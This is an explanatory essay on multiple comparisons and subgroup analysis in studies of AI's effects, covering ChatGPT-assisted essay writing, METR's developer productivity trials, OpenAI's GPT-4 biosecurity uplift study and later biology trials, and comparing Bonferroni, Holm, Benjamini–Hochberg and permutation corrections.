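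Jelson and colleagues avoid this mistake. They report the averages of the two shares without testing them, and test other measures instead: the number of questions students asked ChatGPT, time spent, how hard the essay was to read, ownership and support for creativity. These tests aren't circular, because if ownership were unrelated to how students used ChatGPT, groups formed from that use would differ in ownership only by chance, and the usual false positive rate would apply.

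Some of the results still follow almost directly from how the groups were formed. Vibe Writers finished faster than the other three groups, but they pasted in their essays, which takes less time than typing. Lead Authors' essays were easier to read than every other group's. Since the other three groups handed in a good deal of ChatGPT's text, this difference may have more to do with how ChatGPT writes than with the students. The model was GPT-3.5-turbo, which is long out of date, so newer models might not give the same result.

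Lead Authors felt more ownership of their essays than Collaborators and Vibe Writers, and the overall difference between the groups was significant (p < 0.001). Jelson and colleagues report no such difference between Lead Authors and Drafters. There were only 11 Drafters, however, so the lack of a significant result doesn't show that writing a draft preserves ownership even if ChatGPT's version replaces it, or that Drafters differ from Vibe Writers. The students also chose how to work, and those who cared most about the essay may have both written more of it and felt more attached to it. The result therefore doesn't establish that making students write more would increase their sense of ownership.

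Jelson and colleagues corrected for the six possible pairs of groups within each measure, but they don't mention a correction across the five measures. The simplest such correction would lower the significance threshold to 0.01. The results for reading difficulty and ownership would easily meet that threshold and time spent (p = 0.009) would barely meet it, but the number of questions asked (p = 0.028) would not.

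The groups' names also don't describe every student accurately. When two of the researchers replayed the keystrokes of a student in the Collaborators group, they found that ChatGPT had written the first draft and supplied most of the ideas, and the student had only made small edits. Some questions can be answered without groups, so the results don't depend on how an algorithm divided the students. Across all 77 students, those who asked ChatGPT more questions wrote longer essays (a rank correlation of 0.49) and spent more time on them (also 0.49).

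To test whether such groups differ in how much they write themselves, researchers could form the groups from one essay and compare them on a second. Even with new students, the test would be just as circular if researchers used the same essay both to form the groups and to compare them.

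## A trial of 16 software developers and its subset analyses

METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools had fewer participants than most essay-writing experiments, but many more tasks per person. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

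The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

The raw averages differed by 34%, but the coin flips had happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI condition. Becker and colleagues adjusted for this with a regression:

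log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(predicted time without AI)

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and e^β is the ratio of the time with AI to the time without it, which was 1.19. Adjusting for the developers' predictions doesn't bias the result, because they made them before the coin flip.

In a later note on how it presented the trial, METR describes the slowdown as less statistically robust than the gap between what developers believed and what happened. That seems right, because the interval for the slowdown nearly reaches zero, but even its lower end is far from the 20% saving developers believed they had made.

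### Many tasks from few people

A coin flip assigned each task to a condition, so each developer worked in both conditions, and differences in speed between developers largely cancelled out. Averaging over many tasks reduced much of the remaining noise, which was large. The published interval implies a standard error of 0.079 on the log scale, and therefore a standard deviation of about 0.62 for single tasks. A task could easily take nearly twice as long as the regression predicted, or about half as long. With only one task per developer, the standard error would have been about 0.31, too large for the trial to detect a 19% slowdown.

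This interval describes what would happen if the same 16 people repeated the trial. Other developers might gain or lose more from AI, and the 246 tasks aren't 246 independent pieces of evidence about them, because only 16 people did the tasks. Becker and colleagues got similar results with standard errors that allow for similarities between one developer's tasks. They got somewhat wider intervals with a bootstrap, which simulates new samples by redrawing developers and then tasks from the data. Since the main interval starts at 2%, a somewhat wider one may include zero.

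The developers also contributed unequally, from 2 to 28 tasks each, according to the participant table in the first version of the paper by Becker and colleagues. Six of them did more than half the tasks. If the effect of AI varies between developers, these 16 provide about as much information as 14 who contributed equally.

Having few people matters most when the question is which kinds of developer benefit. Seven of the 16 had used Cursor before the trial and nine hadn't. Suppose the true effect of AI varies between developers with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the log scale, or roughly 20% in either direction. The difference between the two groups then has a standard error of at least

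√(0.2²/7 + 0.2²/9) ≈ 0.10

even if everyone completes thousands of tasks. With the actual number of tasks, it is about 0.19. If AI made no difference to the developers who knew Cursor, the others would have to be slowed by more than 40% for the gap to be significant. Becker and colleagues found similar slowdowns in the two groups, but the trial could easily have missed a difference large enough to matter.

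### Twenty explanations for the slowdown

The slowdown surprised almost everyone, so Becker and colleagues looked for reasons. In the first version of the paper, they examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for 5, unclear evidence for 9 and evidence against 6. In a revised version, they added another explanation with unclear evidence, that developers who rely heavily on AI may have declined to take part.

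Becker and colleagues warn that they are "not powered for statistically significant multiple comparisons when subsetting our data", and call their analysis of 20 possible explanations speculative. Much of that analysis relies on interviews and screen recordings, so it did not involve 20 separate statistical tests. But the appendices divide the data in about fifteen ways, including by month, by earlier use of AI tools and by how developers described their use of AI during the trial. The warning is appropriate, though some readers will remember only the table that sorts the explanations into likely, unclear and unlikely.

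One of the five favoured explanations is that the developers already knew their projects too well for AI to add much. Becker and colleagues examined this by comparing familiar and unfamiliar tasks. They asked about familiarity only in the second half of the trial, which left about 120 tasks. They chose a cut-off that split these roughly evenly, so each combination of familiarity and condition had about 30 tasks. AI slowed developers more on familiar tasks, which Becker and colleagues call moderate evidence for the explanation.

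The comparison by familiarity is better than the one by Cursor experience because the same developer can have both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. But the standard error of the difference is about 0.22. If AI made no difference on unfamiliar tasks, it would have to slow developers by about 50% on familiar ones for the gap to be significant. The paper describes intervals for each group's effect but not for the difference between them, which an interaction test would examine. The label "moderate" therefore seems generous, although several developers said in interviews that AI helped most with things they didn't know.

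A second split, by how much developers needed to look things up, gives a result in the same direction, but the paper's description of it is contradictory. The top rating of 3 meant that a developer could work entirely from memory, yet the text labels ratings above 2 as a high need for outside resources. This is probably a mistake in the description, but if the analysis used the same labels, the finding would be reversed.

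Some comparisons depend on very few developers. For example, Becker and colleagues report no difference between developers with and without experience of chatbots such as ChatGPT, but 93% of the 16 had that experience, so the group without it appears to be one person.

Leaving out a few people can also change the estimate a lot. Three developers didn't finish some of the tasks they had to do without AI, and excluding them raises the estimated slowdown from 19% to 42%. Excluding everyone who left any assigned task unfinished gives an estimate of 21%. Becker and colleagues present these figures as evidence that unfinished tasks didn't cause the slowdown, which is reasonable because none of the estimates shows a speedup. But if removing three people can double the overall estimate, comparisons between groups of seven and nine must be very sensitive to who is included.

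### The most experienced Cursor user

The subset result that attracted the most attention came from one developer. Becker and colleagues grouped tasks by how many hours each task's developer had spent using Cursor by then, including hours during the trial. They found no clear improvement over the first 50 hours. Only one developer passed 50 hours, and was roughly 25% faster with AI after that point. They wrote that developers might benefit from much longer practice with Cursor, but also that heavy users might have become slower without AI, and that the analysis was underpowered.

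The software engineer Simon Willison cited this developer to support his theory that AI tools have a steeper learning curve than most people expect. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?*, from a newsletter for software engineers, put the developer's gain at 38% and quoted Willison's interpretation, but noted that a sample of one isn't very representative. The blogger Sean Goedecke doubted that the learning curve is steep, partly because the same breakdown showed no difference by hours of Cursor use.

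After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down. Becker and colleagues added a footnote saying that including the second developer would change the estimate for the over-50-hours group from a speedup of roughly 25% to roughly zero. They left the chart unchanged so that it would treat every developer's original answers the same way. *Reading the METR Productivity Study* (2026), a post on a personal blog, mentions the footnote and concludes that there isn't enough data to say what happens after long practice. That reading is better than either of the earlier ones, and it was already right before the correction, because no developer completed more than 28 tasks. Even with 28, the interval around a 25% saving would run from about 53% less time to 18% more.

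Chance alone would also make some developers appear much faster with AI. If AI slowed every developer by 19% and each completed 15 tasks with the noise estimated above, about 29% of them would still appear faster with AI. The best of the 16 would, on average, appear to save about 32% of their time. In the actual trial, 25% of developers appeared faster. Developers may well differ in how much AI helps them, but neither the 25% share nor one large speedup is evidence that they do.

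### The follow-up with 57 developers

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, using newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported on it in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones contributed over 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. METR (2026) gives a separate estimate for each group, shown here with the 2025 result. The last two columns convert the published percentages to the log scale.

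| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Log estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.174 | 0.079 |
| Follow-up, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | −0.198 | 0.144 |
| Follow-up, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | −0.041 | 0.063 |

It is tempting to conclude that AI helped the returning developers much more than the new ones. The two groups contain different people, so it is reasonable to treat the estimates as independent. The difference divided by its standard error is then

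(−0.198 + 0.041) / √(0.144² + 0.063²) = −0.157 / 0.157 = −1.0

This gives a p-value of about 0.3. The ratio of time with AI to time without it was about 15% lower among returning developers, but the interval runs from 37% lower to 16% higher. Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret, because the new developers came from a more diverse set of projects, including smaller and less mature ones.

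Some readers misread the subgroup results. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warns about posts that claimed METR had found an 18% productivity boost, when that figure came from only ten people in the study. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes the original group's estimate as "essentially unchanged" and the effect on new developers as much weaker. The original group's estimate had in fact gone from 19% slower to 18% faster, a change that is easy to miss if one overlooks the signs.

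The change from +19% to −18% would be significant, at 2.3 standard errors, if the two estimates were independent. But the ten returning developers were among the original 16, and they chose to come back. A fair comparison would use those ten developers' own 2025 results, though it still would not separate the effect of better tools from other changes between the studies.

### Tasks that never reached the coin flip

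METR considers the follow-up data unreliable because more developers were refusing to do half of their work without AI, a problem unrelated to the number of comparisons. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

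Suppose AI halves the time for 40% of a developer's tasks and cuts it by 5% for the rest, and the developer submits only tasks from the 5% group. The experiment will then find a saving of about 5%, although the average across all tasks is 23%. Recruiting more developers who behave like this would only narrow the interval around 5%. A correction for multiple comparisons would widen the interval but leave it centred on 5%, because it doesn't add data on the tasks the developer left out.

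If developers hold back tasks before random assignment, the comparison among the tasks they submit is still fair. Dropping a task after assignment is worse, because the two conditions may then contain different kinds of work. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the slowest of these tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it was.

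METR thinks the estimates are probably a lower bound on the true benefit, and that AI was likely speeding up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. A downward bias is plausible, but some other problems could push the estimates either way. For example, developers who did other things while AI agents ran found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

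### The largest of 57 estimates

METR published the data, so others could look for differences that the two group averages might not show. The blogger TFD's *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) first estimates a 6% reduction in time across all developers. A weighted average of METR's two estimates gives the same figure, with an interval from about 16% less time to 5% more.

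TFD then examined whether AI saved more time on tasks where developers had predicted a large saving. The raw difference between the two predictions gave odd results, so TFD split the tasks by whether the predicted saving was at least 60 minutes. The estimated saving was 12% for tasks that met this threshold and 5% for the others. TFD acknowledges that the threshold came from some experimentation aimed at finding a large difference. The gap is therefore partly a result of that search, and TFD gives no interval for it.

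The follow-up could have used a threshold that didn't depend on its own data. In the 2025 trial, Becker and colleagues found no slowdown on tasks where developers predicted a time saving of at least 33%, and more slowdown where they predicted a smaller one. Applying that threshold to the follow-up would have tested the earlier subgroup finding on mostly new people, though the selection problems that METR describes would have remained.

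For differences between developers, TFD reports a 25% saving for the person with the largest of 57 estimates. That estimate can be the largest because AI helps that developer a lot, because the developer was lucky in which tasks the coin flip assigned to AI, or both. The luck won't carry over to the next set of tasks. Suppose AI saved everyone exactly 6%, and each developer completed 14 tasks as noisy as those in 2025. Estimating each developer's effect separately would then give a largest estimated saving of more than 50% on average.

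TFD avoided most of this exaggeration by using a mixed-effects model, which estimates all the developers together and pulls each one's result towards the average (partial pooling). If the model's assumptions hold, the 25% is already adjusted for luck. But the amount of pulling depends on how much the true effects vary between developers, which is hard to estimate from 57 noisy results. Without an interval, readers can't tell how uncertain the 25% is.

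TFD used the figure to explore how much selection might matter. It assumed that half of the developers and tasks were missing and that the missing ones resembled the high end of the observed results, which gave an overall saving of 20%. TFD says that this estimate deliberately leans towards large savings and isn't a best guess, and that no method can truly correct for missing observations. The exercise is still useful because it shows that the true saving could be several times the observed one, but the size of the adjustment comes from the assumptions.

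### Asking developers, or giving everyone the same task

METR has since tried other ways to measure the effect of AI, including asking people. In a survey published in May 2026, respondents thought AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026 (METR, 2026). METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any subgroup, and METR suggests that they had its earlier findings about overestimation in mind. This is plausible, but some subgroup had to give the lowest answers, and METR thought of the explanation after seeing which one did. METR also suspects that the highest answers overstate the change, so the survey is a poor substitute for measuring time.

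The other approach is to give everyone the same task in an experiment. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, participants had eight hours to reduce the running time of a program that fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Claude models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

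In this design, participants can't hold back tasks and nobody has to work without AI, which removes two of the main problems with the follow-up. But it compares a newer model with an older one, so it doesn't measure the benefit of AI over working unaided. Each person also works with only one model, so differences in skill between people no longer cancel out. The single task may not be typical of research. Comparing experienced and inexperienced researchers this way would take many more people, because each person provides only one result.

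## A biosecurity study in which the correction decided the result

METR's main result came from all its data, and its doubtful findings came from dividing the data. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) instead divided its data into many small comparisons and found none significant after correcting for all of them, although a single test of overall accuracy would have been significant.

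Fifty biology experts with PhDs and 50 students took part. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people in each cohort to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other 25 to use only the internet. Everyone did the same five research tasks. Graders scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which answers came from people with GPT-4. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult people found it.

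Experts with GPT-4 scored on average 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. Among students, the gains were 0.25 and 0.41 points. OpenAI ran a one-sided t-test (a test for an effect only in the expected direction) for every measure, task and cohort. After a Bonferroni correction, none of the differences was statistically significant. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, where uplift means the improvement from having the AI.

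According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had assessed only that measure, with no need to correct for multiple comparisons. The footnote doesn't specify the cohort, but it most likely refers to the experts. The students' gain of 0.25 points would be significant only if their average scores had a standard deviation of no more than about half a point, which is very small on a ten-point scale.

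### What dividing the data cost

OpenAI doesn't say how many tests it corrected for. Five tasks, five measures and two cohorts make 50 combinations, so the threshold was probably 0.05/50 = 0.001. It would have been less strict if OpenAI had treated each cohort or each measure as a separate family of tests.

With n people per arm, the smallest standardised effect that a one-sided test detects with 80% power is approximately

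d = (z + 0.84) × √(2/n)

where z is the number of standard errors needed for significance. With 25 people per arm, the square root is 0.28. At a threshold of 0.05, z is 1.64 and the detectable effect is d = 0.70. At 0.001, z is 3.09 and the detectable effect is d = 1.11. (An exact calculation for the t-test gives 0.71 and 1.17.) The table shows how both the detectable effect and the power depend on the choice of family.

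| Tests in the family | Number | Threshold | Effect detectable with 80% power | Power if the true effect is d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total accuracy, one cohort | 1 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 55% |
| Total accuracy, each cohort | 2 | 0.025 | 0.79 | 42% |
| Accuracy on each task, each cohort | 10 | 0.005 | 0.97 | 21% |
| Every measure, task and cohort | 50 | 0.001 | 1.11 | 9% |

The loss of power is larger than the table shows, because a score on one task is also noisier than an average over five. Suppose GPT-4 improves accuracy by 0.5 standard deviations on every task, and a person's scores on any two tasks correlate at 0.3. The average of the five scores then varies less than a single score does, so the same improvement amounts to d = 0.75. A single test of total accuracy would detect it about 85% of the time. A test of one task would detect it 55% of the time at the uncorrected threshold and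 9% of the time at the corrected one. The chance that at least one of the five tasks would pass the corrected threshold is below 40%.

The footnote gives a rough range for the missing p-value. If total accuracy would have been significant if tested alone, but not at 0.001, its p-value was between 0.001 and 0.05, which could mean anything from quite strong evidence to a borderline result.

### Was total accuracy the obvious test?

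Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued in an essay that OpenAI had used the wrong analysis. In his view, a Bonferroni correction suits a "fishing expedition", in which researchers try many unrelated tests without a clear hypothesis. Marcus thinks OpenAI needed only one test and no correction, because it had an obvious question from the start, whether people with a language model give more accurate answers. By correcting anyway, he argued, OpenAI underreported a result that should count as significant. He guesses that the mistake was unintentional.

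He is right that OpenAI's correction was suited to a different question. Fifty corrected tests are a reasonable way to look for particular combinations of task, measure and cohort in which GPT-4 helps. But a modest gain spread evenly across the tasks can fail every one of those tests, so they are a poor way to find out whether GPT-4 helps overall.

But total accuracy counts as the single test only if OpenAI chose it beforehand. Total completeness and the number of answers that reached a worrying score would also have been natural choices, and OpenAI could have tested any of these in experts, in students or in everyone together. Its report mentions no preregistration or analysis plan, so readers can't tell whether total accuracy was the main outcome from the start or stood out afterwards. Accuracy does come first in OpenAI's list of measures, which is some evidence for Marcus's view, though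 much weaker than a dated plan would be. If OpenAI picked total accuracy from the totals for five measures in two cohorts, the appropriate Bonferroni threshold would be 0.005, and the footnote doesn't show whether the result would pass.

Marcus's own proposal meets this objection. He asks for a repeat with more experts and "a single preregistered test with no Bonferroni correction".

Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, and on all five tasks more experts reached that score with GPT-4 than without it. Marcus compares this to five coin flips all coming up tails, which has a probability of 1 in 32. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so if the stronger ones happened to be in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to do better on every task. If the differences between the groups on any two tasks had a correlation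 of 0.5, all five would favour GPT-4 by chance about one time in six.

He also points out that, on one task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold, compared with 1 of the 25 without it, and he calls this a fourfold increase. A one-sided exact test gives a p-value of about 0.17, and the interval for the ratio runs from about a half to more than 30. Corrections for multiple comparisons are also meant to guard against picking out one striking task from five.

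Marcus has a good point about the threshold, which is arbitrary and throws away information. Even in the best case, when the threshold falls at the median of a bell curve, counting who is above it loses about as much information as discarding a third of the participants. OpenAI tried several thresholds. At 7 and 8, the experts' totals showed moderately large effects that weren't significant, and on most tasks too few people scored 9 or 10 for a useful analysis.

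Experts gained 0.88 points with GPT-4 and students gained 0.25, but the two groups used different versions of the model. The experts had a special research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version, which sometimes refused. The difference in gains could therefore come from expertise, the model version or both. The study of writing ownership had the same problem with genre and type of help. The difference between experts and students may also be due to chance. If the footnote refers to the experts, and the students' scores varied about as much, the gap of 0.63 points is at most about 1.7 standard errors from zero.

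In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) argued that neither OpenAI's findings nor those of a similar study by the research organisation RAND should be considered conclusive. He noted that the same differences could have been significant with many more participants. He also described a weakness in OpenAI's scoring: a person who missed an early step got no credit for later ones. Someone who made one early mistake could therefore score about the same as someone who had found almost nothing. This probably added noise to a study that already had little statistical power.

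Walsh's account of the dispute over the correction is slightly too broad. He writes that "the results" would have been significant without it, but the claim in the footnote applies only to total accuracy.

### Which mistake costs more

OpenAI intended the study as a step towards a "tripwire" that would warn of a dangerous model. In the study's discussion, OpenAI says that false negatives may be much more harmful than false positives here, and that standard statistical methods mostly guard against false positives. Its choice of a strict correction fits poorly with this concern, because strict corrections make false negatives more likely.

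In a single test with 25 people per arm, lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.001 reduces the rate of false alarms by 4.9 percentage points and raises the rate of missed effects by about 46 points if the true effect is d = 0.5. If a real effect of that size and no effect are equally likely beforehand, the stricter threshold is worthwhile only if a false alarm is more than nine times as harmful as a miss. For a tripwire, a miss is probably more harmful than a false alarm.

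This doesn't justify running all 50 tests at the 0.05 level. If GPT-4 had no effect, they would produce 2.5 false alarms on average, and a study that nearly always raises an alarm is no use as a warning either.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a framework for studies of whether AI helps people cause harm. They want such studies to guard more against missed effects than against false positives, the reverse of the usual priority in behavioural science, because overlooking a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm. A study should have at least 95% power at a threshold of 0.05 to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety. Corrections for multiple comparisons should be lenient, and researchers should report p-values with and without them. If a result isn't significant, researchers should run an equivalence test, which checks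 whether the data rule out effects large enough to matter.

Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as the ratio of people's performance with AI to their performance without it, and give 1.15 for the GPT-4 study. Their example of a smallest effect of concern is a ratio of 5. That could suit a success rate, which can rise from 2% to 10%, but not OpenAI's 10-point scale, where anyone who scores above 2 unaided can't improve fivefold. A study planned around such a large effect could also reach 95% power with few people and still miss a doubling in performance.

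*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, by contrast, recommends a p-value threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, partly because these trials influence deployment decisions. It allows a less strict threshold for direct replications and for preregistered studies with over 1,000 people per group. It also advises treating p-values as a continuous scale of evidence, with labels such as "suggestive" and "strong" in place of "significant" and "non-significant". Nobody has yet tested whether following these guidelines improves research.

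### Would more people or a single outcome settle it?

A large enough sample can meet both requirements. The figures below are for a two-sided test of a true effect of d = 0.5, with people split evenly between two conditions.

| Threshold | Power | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | 128 |
| 0.05 | 95% | about 210 |
| 0.005 | 80% | about 215 |
| 0.005 | 95% | about 320 |

Meeting both standards takes about two and a half times the usual sample and more than six times the 50 experts OpenAI had, even without testing whether experts and students differ. For an effect of d = 0.35, in the middle of the range the guidelines suggest when there is no better estimate, the total sample is about 650.

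Money is one obstacle to a larger study, but OpenAI also limited the number of participants because each repeat of the study teaches another group of people more about biological threats.

Choosing a single primary outcome requires no extra resources and avoids dividing whichever significance threshold the researchers prefer. This makes much better use of 25 people per arm, but the sample is still small. Even with one test at 0.05, the study has 95% power only for effects of about d = 0.93 or more. Researchers also still have to choose between 0.05 and 0.005. If total accuracy had been the only planned test and had given p = 0.02, the result would count as a warning under Vaccaro and colleagues' standard and as suggestive under the guidelines.

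These two verdicts are compatible if publishing a claim and taking precautions have separate thresholds. A developer could reasonably describe p = 0.02 as suggestive evidence, add safeguards and start a larger study. It would be wrong to treat the failure to reach 0.005 as evidence of safety. Both sets of advice also include preregistration and reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals, which would have resolved much of the argument about the GPT-4 study.

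### How a later trial chose its outcome

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the 153-novice trial mentioned earlier. It ran for eight weeks in a real laboratory, with harmless stand-ins for dangerous materials. The researchers preregistered one primary outcome, completion of all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three, and the one-sided p-value was 0.759.

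This design avoided the argument over which test should count, but the outcome turned out to be too rare to give a precise estimate. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of people would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Only nine people succeeded, and at least eight of them would have had to be in the AI group for a significant result. The interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three quarters. An average score, like OpenAI's total accuracy, would have used more information about how far each person got.

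The trial had four secondary outcomes, one for each task. Hong and colleagues didn't correct for multiple comparisons among them, arguing that each task reflects a distinct skill and that a correction would be too conservative. Their choice is reasonable if readers treat each task as a separate question, but four independent tests still have a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive when there is no effect.

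The strongest secondary result was for growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, the p-value was 0.025. Hong and colleagues write in their discussion that AI access "did improve" performance on this task. That is too firm, because the result for everyone missed the 0.05 threshold and neither p-value would pass a correction for four tests. People also decided how often to attend after learning whether they had AI, so random assignment protects the second comparison less against bias.

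The researchers used interaction tests to compare subgroups, mostly following a plan written before they knew who had been in which group. They found no significant sign that the benefit depended on reasoning ability or on earlier experience with biology or AI. Only the cell-growing task had enough successes and failures for these tests, so the tests could easily have missed a real difference.

These results are weak evidence about current models, because OpenAI tested a version of GPT-4 from June 2023 without web browsing or other tools. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with mid-2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without AI, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The study had only 57 participants, but an effect that large can be detected in a small sample. These were computer tasks, which may partly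 explain the contrast with the laboratory trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined the participants' transcripts from that trial and found that the models' advice was also often wrong. It reports that 2026 models give more accurate advice.

Developers still read too much into small studies without a clear effect. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the AI company Reflection tested whether its new model helped novices plan a biological threat more than another model, Kimi K3, did. It writes that, because of the small sample and a significant outlier, "we can only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift". But a small sample and an outlier are reasons not to rule out a material benefit so firmly. Finding no difference between two models also can't show that neither helps, because both might help equally.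 Reflection treats the trial as only one part of its risk assessment, however. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, had already recommended that reports of such studies state clearly what the studies do and don't have enough statistical power to show.

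## Statistical corrections and when to use them

The Bonferroni correction, which OpenAI used in its biosecurity study, is the simplest, but another correction can usually detect more real effects. Statisticians still disagree about when researchers need a correction at all.

### Three corrections on six p-values

Suppose the researchers in the invented study compare the two versions on clarity and originality in each of the three genres. They get six p-values, five of which are below 0.05. The table shows each correction's threshold for each p-value.

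| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Number that pass | | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The Bonferroni correction compares each p-value with 0.05/6, and only 0.004 is below that threshold. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%, however the tests are correlated. Pawitan and Sjölander (2020) give a short proof in *Dealing with multiple testing*. If four of the six null hypotheses are true, the chance of rejecting at least one of those four is at most 4 × 0.05/6, or 3.3%. If all six are true, the chance of rejecting at least one is at most 5%.

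Holm's method relaxes the threshold after each p-value that passes. The researchers compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first failure. Here 0.004 and 0.009 pass, but 0.019 fails, and so do all the larger p-values.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and also requires no assumption about correlation. Suppose again that four of the six null hypotheses are true. Before the researchers reach the first true null, they can have passed at most the two real effects, so the threshold at that point is no higher than 0.05/4. The chance that any of the four true nulls has a p-value below 0.05/4 is at most 5%. Every result that passes Bonferroni also passes Holm's method, and sometimes others do too. The main reason to prefer Bonferroni is that it is easier to apply to confidence intervals.

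The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead. With m tests, the researchers compare the i-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × i/m and find the largest p-value that meets its threshold. That p-value and all smaller ones pass. Here the largest is 0.030, so four results pass. A third p-value of 0.028 would also have passed, even though its own threshold is 0.025, because 0.030 meets its threshold.

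This weaker guarantee keeps false positives to at most 5% of the significant results, on average, over many repeated studies. It doesn't mean that each of these four results has a 5% chance of being false. If all six null hypotheses are true, every significant result is a false positive, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate, as *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* explains. If some effects are real, the chance of at least one false positive can exceed 5%.

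According to the review *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), the procedure works when tests are independent or positively related. That assumption is reasonable for scores on several scales from one rater. The Benjamini–Yekutieli variant works under any dependence, but it divides all the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For six tests this sum is 2.45, which lowers the first threshold to 0.0034. None of the six results passes, and the variant is stricter than Bonferroni in this example.

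Adding tests with obvious answers can also change Benjamini–Hochberg results. If researchers added five comparisons with tiny p-values, 0.045 would become the tenth smallest of 11 and would pass because its threshold would rise to 0.0455. Under Holm's method, the five additions would pass first and the original six would keep their thresholds.

### Gaining power from the design

Some corrections are designed for comparing several systems. Suppose the invented study had four versions of the assistant and 12 people per version. Tukey's test compares all six pairs. It counts two versions as different only if the gap between their averages is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest averages would be in 95% of studies where all four versions were equally good. Dunnett's test compares three new versions with a control, such as the existing version, but not with each other.

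| Comparisons among four versions | Correction | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| One pair | None | 8.2 points |
| Three versions against a control | Dunnett | 9.9 points |
| Three versions against a control | Bonferroni | 10.2 points |
| All six pairs | Tukey | 10.9 points |
| All six pairs | Bonferroni | 11.3 points |

Both tests gain power by accounting for the data that the comparisons share. They assume that scores are roughly normal and vary by about the same amount for each version. The researchers gain more power by dropping the three comparisons they don't need than by replacing Bonferroni with a better method.

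Permutation methods can take advantage of any pattern of correlation between tests. In one such method, minP, the researchers shuffle which people used which version, rerun every test and record the smallest p-value. They repeat this thousands of times to learn how small the smallest p-value tends to be by chance, then set the threshold so that only 5% of shuffles produce a p-value below it. Each person's scores stay together in the shuffle, which preserves the correlations.

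If the 12 tests in the invented study correlated at 0.5, the minP threshold would be about 0.006, and at 0.8 it would be about 0.010, compared with 0.0042 under Bonferroni. The method works especially well when the tests are alternative analyses of the same question. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* simulated data with no link between oxygen levels and complications after surgery and analysed each dataset in 48 ways. With 100 patients, at least one analysis was significant in about 70% of the datasets. The minP adjustment kept this rate at 5%, and Bonferroni was stricter than necessary.

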